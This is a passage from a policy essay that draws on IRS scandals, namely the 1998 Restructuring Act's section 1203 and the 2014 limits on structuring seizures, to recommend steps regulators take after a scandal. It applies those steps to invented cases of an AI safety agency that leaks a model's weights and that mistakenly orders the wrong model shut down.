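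Levies fell by 80% in fiscal 1999, the first full year under the Act, while enforcement staff fell by only 5%. From 2001 levies rose again, although staff numbers kept falling. By 2006 levies had passed their 1997 level, according to *IRS Collection Enforcement* by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University. Taxpayers still had the right to a hearing in 2006, so that right evidently didn't stop the IRS from using levies. Much of the early fall was probably a temporary effect of fear, training and new paperwork. Seizures, however, had recovered only to 590, and the inspector general said in *Trends in Compliance Activities Through Fiscal Year 2005* that they would probably never return to their old level.

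GAO's *Tax Administration* (2002) found that the IRS filed 15 liens per 100 collection cases it closed in 1996 and 14 per 100 in 2001. Nearly all of the fall in liens therefore came from closing fewer cases. Levies, by contrast, dropped from 62 to 22 per 100 closed cases over the same period.

The Act's effect on audits is the hardest to work out. Audits of individuals fell by 22% in fiscal 1997, before the hearings could have affected them. Staff time on these audits fell by 41% between 1996 and 2001, and the IRS moved many simple checks on tax credits to the staff who process returns. But the Act caused some of the loss of staff time, because it required the IRS to improve service to the public. Field collectors spent 14% of their time on taxpayer assistance in 2000, up from 4% in 1996. GAO could not determine how much of the fall in productivity the Act had caused.

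The decline did real damage. By the end of fiscal 2001 the IRS had put off collecting an estimated $16.1 billion from 1.3 million taxpayers. It audited 24% of large corporations in 1997 but only 12% in 2003, although the hearings had not been about those audits. Yet the total that the IRS brought in through collection barely fell, from $29.9 billion in 1997 to $29.2 billion in 1999, and then rose to $35.5 billion in 2003. Many debtors pay after a letter, and a strong economy probably helped. Tax collection therefore suffered less than the collapse in levies suggests, though GAO did see limited signs that more people were failing to file returns.

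### The case for the new rights

Taxpayers had good reason to want more protection. Before the Act, the IRS could levy wages without first giving the taxpayer a hearing. In 1996, GAO's *Tax Administration* reported that GAO could not tell whether the agency's controls against abuse were adequate. In June 1997, before the hearings, a national commission recommended overhauling the agency. GAO's *IRS Restructuring Act* (2000) explains that Congress was responding to concerns that the IRS put revenue ahead of fairness.

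The Act dealt with some causes of abuse directly. It forbade managers to judge employees by how much tax they collected, and it gave more relief to people who owed tax only because a spouse had hidden income on a joint return. It also created the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). At least 60% of the staff in GAO's survey thought section 1203 had helped promote accountability and respect for taxpayers' rights. Accounting Today's *Mixed news on IRS employees* reports that harassment incidents later dropped, although employees who rarely confront debtors have fewer chances to harass them.

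Some of the 10,000 seizures a year were probably unjustified, and taxpayers are better off without those. But Congress could have kept nearly all of that benefit without section 1203, since a hearing lets a taxpayer stop a bad levy before it happens. Section 1203 made collectors risk their jobs over justified seizures too, because any debtor could make a complaint.

### Seizing bank accounts over small deposits

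American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, because drug dealers and other criminals handle a lot of cash. Splitting up deposits to avoid these reports is a crime called structuring. If a restaurant owner takes in $15,000 in cash and deposits $8,000 on Monday and $7,000 on Tuesday to avoid a report, she has broken the law even if she earned all the money honestly. The IRS could seize the account if it showed a judge probable cause, and the government could keep the money without charging her with a crime.

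On 25 October 2014 the New York Times reported on people who had lost money this way. One was Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa. The IRS had taken nearly $33,000 from her account. She said she had kept her deposits small because her mother had told her this saved the bank paperwork.

The IRS had changed its policy about a week before the article appeared. It would no longer seize money solely for structuring if the money came from a legal source, unless the circumstances were exceptional and a senior official approved. The agency said it had been reviewing its cases for a year, but officials later told TIGTA that they had also worried about the agency's reputation. The Justice Department announced a similar policy in March 2015.

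TIGTA then reviewed a random sample of investigations from fiscal 2012 to 2014 and published the results in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). Auditors could establish the source of the money in 278 cases. In 252 of them (91%), they found no sign of illegal money or of any crime besides the alleged structuring, although IRS investigators had identified tax violations in 21 of the 252. The government had kept $17.1 million in the 231 cases without identified tax violations.

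Many of the owners had broken the structuring law. TIGTA read the records of 229 interviews, and in 141 of them the owner knew about the reporting form and admitted keeping transactions under the limit. Richard Weber, the head of IRS criminal investigation, insisted that his staff had never violated the law, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. He was probably right about most cases. The overreach was mainly that the seizures were disproportionate, since the programme was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises.

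Some owners may not have been guilty even of structuring. In 54 interviews they gave a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance policy that limited their cash transactions. In 43 of those cases TIGTA found no evidence that the IRS had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners took her case as far as a judge's ruling, and she won because the government had filed too late. The agencies also had a financial reason to continue, because police forces that helped with a case could receive up to 80% of the forfeited money.

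The number of investigations with such seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in 2015. About 9% of TIGTA's sample involved illegal money or activity. At that rate, about 20 of the average 213 investigations a year before the change would have involved illegal money or activity. The IRS may therefore have dropped most of the disproportionate seizures and kept pursuing criminals' money. This is only a rough check, because TIGTA's figures don't show what the 22 investigations concerned, and the numbers had started falling before the policy changed. Tax Controversy 360's *Taxpayer Advocate Questions IRS CID's Narrow Reading* notes that TIGTA found several lapses in following the new policy.

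The IRS did not begin inviting owners to ask for their money back until June 2016, 20 months after changing its policy. It sent about 1,861 letters and had received 454 petitions by the time of TIGTA's report. TIGTA argued that the agency should return the money to the 231 owners without requiring them to apply, since some might be too wary of the government to do so.

A later IRS chief could have reversed the policy. Four days after TIGTA's report, members of both parties reintroduced a bill to write the limit into law, as Money Laundering Watch (2017) reported. Congress included the limit in the Taxpayer First Act, which President Trump signed on 1 July 2019. The IRS can now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner was trying to hide another offence. Owners can also ask for a prompt court hearing.

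### Why the two corrections had different effects

The 1998 Act removed few of the IRS's powers, but Section 1203 worked like a general restriction because almost any attempt to collect a debt could lead to a complaint. The 2014 policy was targeted. It changed which cases the agency took without putting employees at risk for doing ordinary work.

Legislators also had much better evidence in 2019 than in 1998, when they acted on alarming stories about many kinds of abuse before GAO had checked them. In 2019 they had a random sample of cases involving one practice. That practice was easier to check, too, because bank records show who deposited what, whereas proving harassment depends on an official's motives.

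Politics and cost probably mattered too. The American Prospect says that many Republicans, especially opponents of taxes, denounced the IRS in 1998 as an overbearing agency that needed punishing. By contrast, few people wanted to defend seizures from restaurant owners. The IRS also lost little by giving up those seizures, which had brought in $130.6 million over four years, and it returned some of that money. We can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most.

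### What to do in the first months after a scandal

Taken together, the two cases suggest the following steps:

1. Preserve the evidence on the first day. The regulator should stop deleting logs, messages and drafts, and give copies to an outside inspector. GAO could not judge the claims of retaliation because the IRS lacked records, and TIGTA complained that the agency had improperly withheld or blacked out documents.
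2. Suspend the disputed practice within about a week, and leave other work alone. A senior official can approve exceptions in writing, and the regulator should publish how many there are.
3. Commission an independent finding based on a random sample. Victims' stories show that an abuse can happen, but not how often it does. TIGTA took two years. A sample of 100 structuring cases would usually have given the share of lawful money to within about six percentage points, and a small team could probably read 100 files in three months. The same inquiry can ask whether the regulator broke the law and who had an interest in accusing it.
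4. Compensate people who clearly lost money, without making them apply. The payments should come from general public funds, so that the regulator does not save money by denying its mistakes.
5. Change the rule that allowed the abuse. The regulator can start by itself, as the European Commission did after its merger defeats, and the legislature can then make the change permanent. Penalties for staff should apply to deliberate abuse, with quick decisions on complaints.
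6. Set a date, perhaps 18 months later, to review the restriction. Unlike a sunset clause, the review should leave both the power and its limits in place unless somebody decides to change them.
7. Measure enforcement before and after, along with staff numbers. TIGTA's *Declining Resources Have Contributed to Unfavorable Trends* (2017) linked weaker results in criminal investigation to shrinking resources, so a fall in cases is not enough to show that a new rule has made investigators timid.

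These steps are meant for abuse that is limited to one practice. If the inspector finds that officials deceived the courts, as British Customs officers did, legislators may have to move the whole function to another body.

### An invented case: the regulator leaks a model

Suppose that in 2029 the United States has an AI safety agency with 30 evaluators. They copy the weights of a model from a company called Marlow onto the agency's server to test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. An intruder uses a contractor's password to steal the weights and publishes them. Anyone with enough computing power can now run the model and strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Some legislators want to halve the agency's budget and forbid it to test models. The agency was already investigating Marlow for a false incident report, and Marlow demands that the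 agency drop the case.

The agency should stop keeping copies of weights, which is the disputed practice here, and continue testing models on developers' own machines. It should also keep the case against Marlow open, under officials who had nothing to do with the leak, because Marlow's incident report may still be inaccurate even though Marlow is a victim.

| Who | In the first week | Over the next six months |
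|---|---|---|
| Head of the agency | Preserves the logs, warns every developer whose weights the agency holds, and takes those copies offline | Tightens security, and stays out of the inquiry |
| Inspector | Takes a copy of the logs | Examines every occasion on which the agency copied weights, and reports within 90 days on how the leak happened and whether the copying was necessary |
| Marlow | Warns its customers and shares its own access logs | Documents its losses, and answers the open case |
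| Congress | Questions the head in public, and asks the inspector to check the testimony | Funds compensation and better security, and waits for the report before changing the agency's powers |
| Courts | Hear urgent requests to make the agency delete other copies | Decide disputes over compensation |
| Police and cybersecurity officials | Look for the intruder and warn likely targets | Track misuse of the model |

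Marlow might find it hard to get compensation in court. US law generally protects the federal government from lawsuits over its officials' judgement calls, and Schneider recovered very little from the European Commission. A law that creates an AI regulator should therefore include a compensation scheme. US taxpayers can already claim up to $100,000 if an IRS employee negligently disregards the law while collecting tax, and up to $1 million if the employee does so recklessly or intentionally. The limits for a stolen frontier model would have to be far higher.

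The inspector should then compare the agency's work before and after the leak. Suppose 30 evaluators completed 60 evaluations in the year before the leak, 45 on developers' machines and 15 on copies of weights. In the year after it, 24 evaluators completed 20, all on developers' machines. The ban explains the loss of the 15 evaluations on copies. Losing a fifth of the staff would cut the other 45 to about 36. The agency completed 16 fewer than that, and neither the ban nor the smaller staff explains the difference.

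Those 16 don't prove that the correction went too far, because new models may take longer to test. The inspector could find out by surveying the evaluators, as GAO did at the IRS, and by studying a few slow cases. If evaluators are avoiding difficult tests for fear of blame, or waiting weeks for signatures that have nothing to do with security, Congress or the agency should loosen the new rules. It would also be a bad sign if the agency dropped a strong case against Marlow, or stopped asking other developers for information it used to request routinely. But if officials approve forty exceptions to the ban on copying in a year, the correction has not gone far enough.

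### If the regulator stops the wrong model

Suppose that AI agents attack a water company and the agency orders Marlow to switch off its model. Two days later Marlow proves that the agents were running on a rival's model. If Congress responded by suspending the power to issue emergency orders, nobody could order the rival to switch off its model while the attack continued. The agency's head should lift the mistaken order at once and, if the evidence is good enough, issue a new one against the rival.

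The regulator should stop identifying models from a single source until the inspector reports. In the meantime, a second official could check each identification, and someone could call the developer before an order takes effect.

The inspector also has to decide whether the officials made a reasonable mistake. If the attacker had forged several logs to incriminate Marlow, punishing the official who signed the order would mostly teach other officials to wait before acting. If the official ignored Marlow's evidence for two days, discipline would be appropriate. The compensation scheme should also cover Marlow's customers, perhaps with a fixed payment for each day they lost access.

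Emergency orders are too rare for their number to show much about the correction's effects. A better measure is how long officials take to decide after a credible warning, including when they decide not to act. If they took six hours before the mistake and now take three days, although the extra check needs only one hour, the correction has probably made them too cautious.
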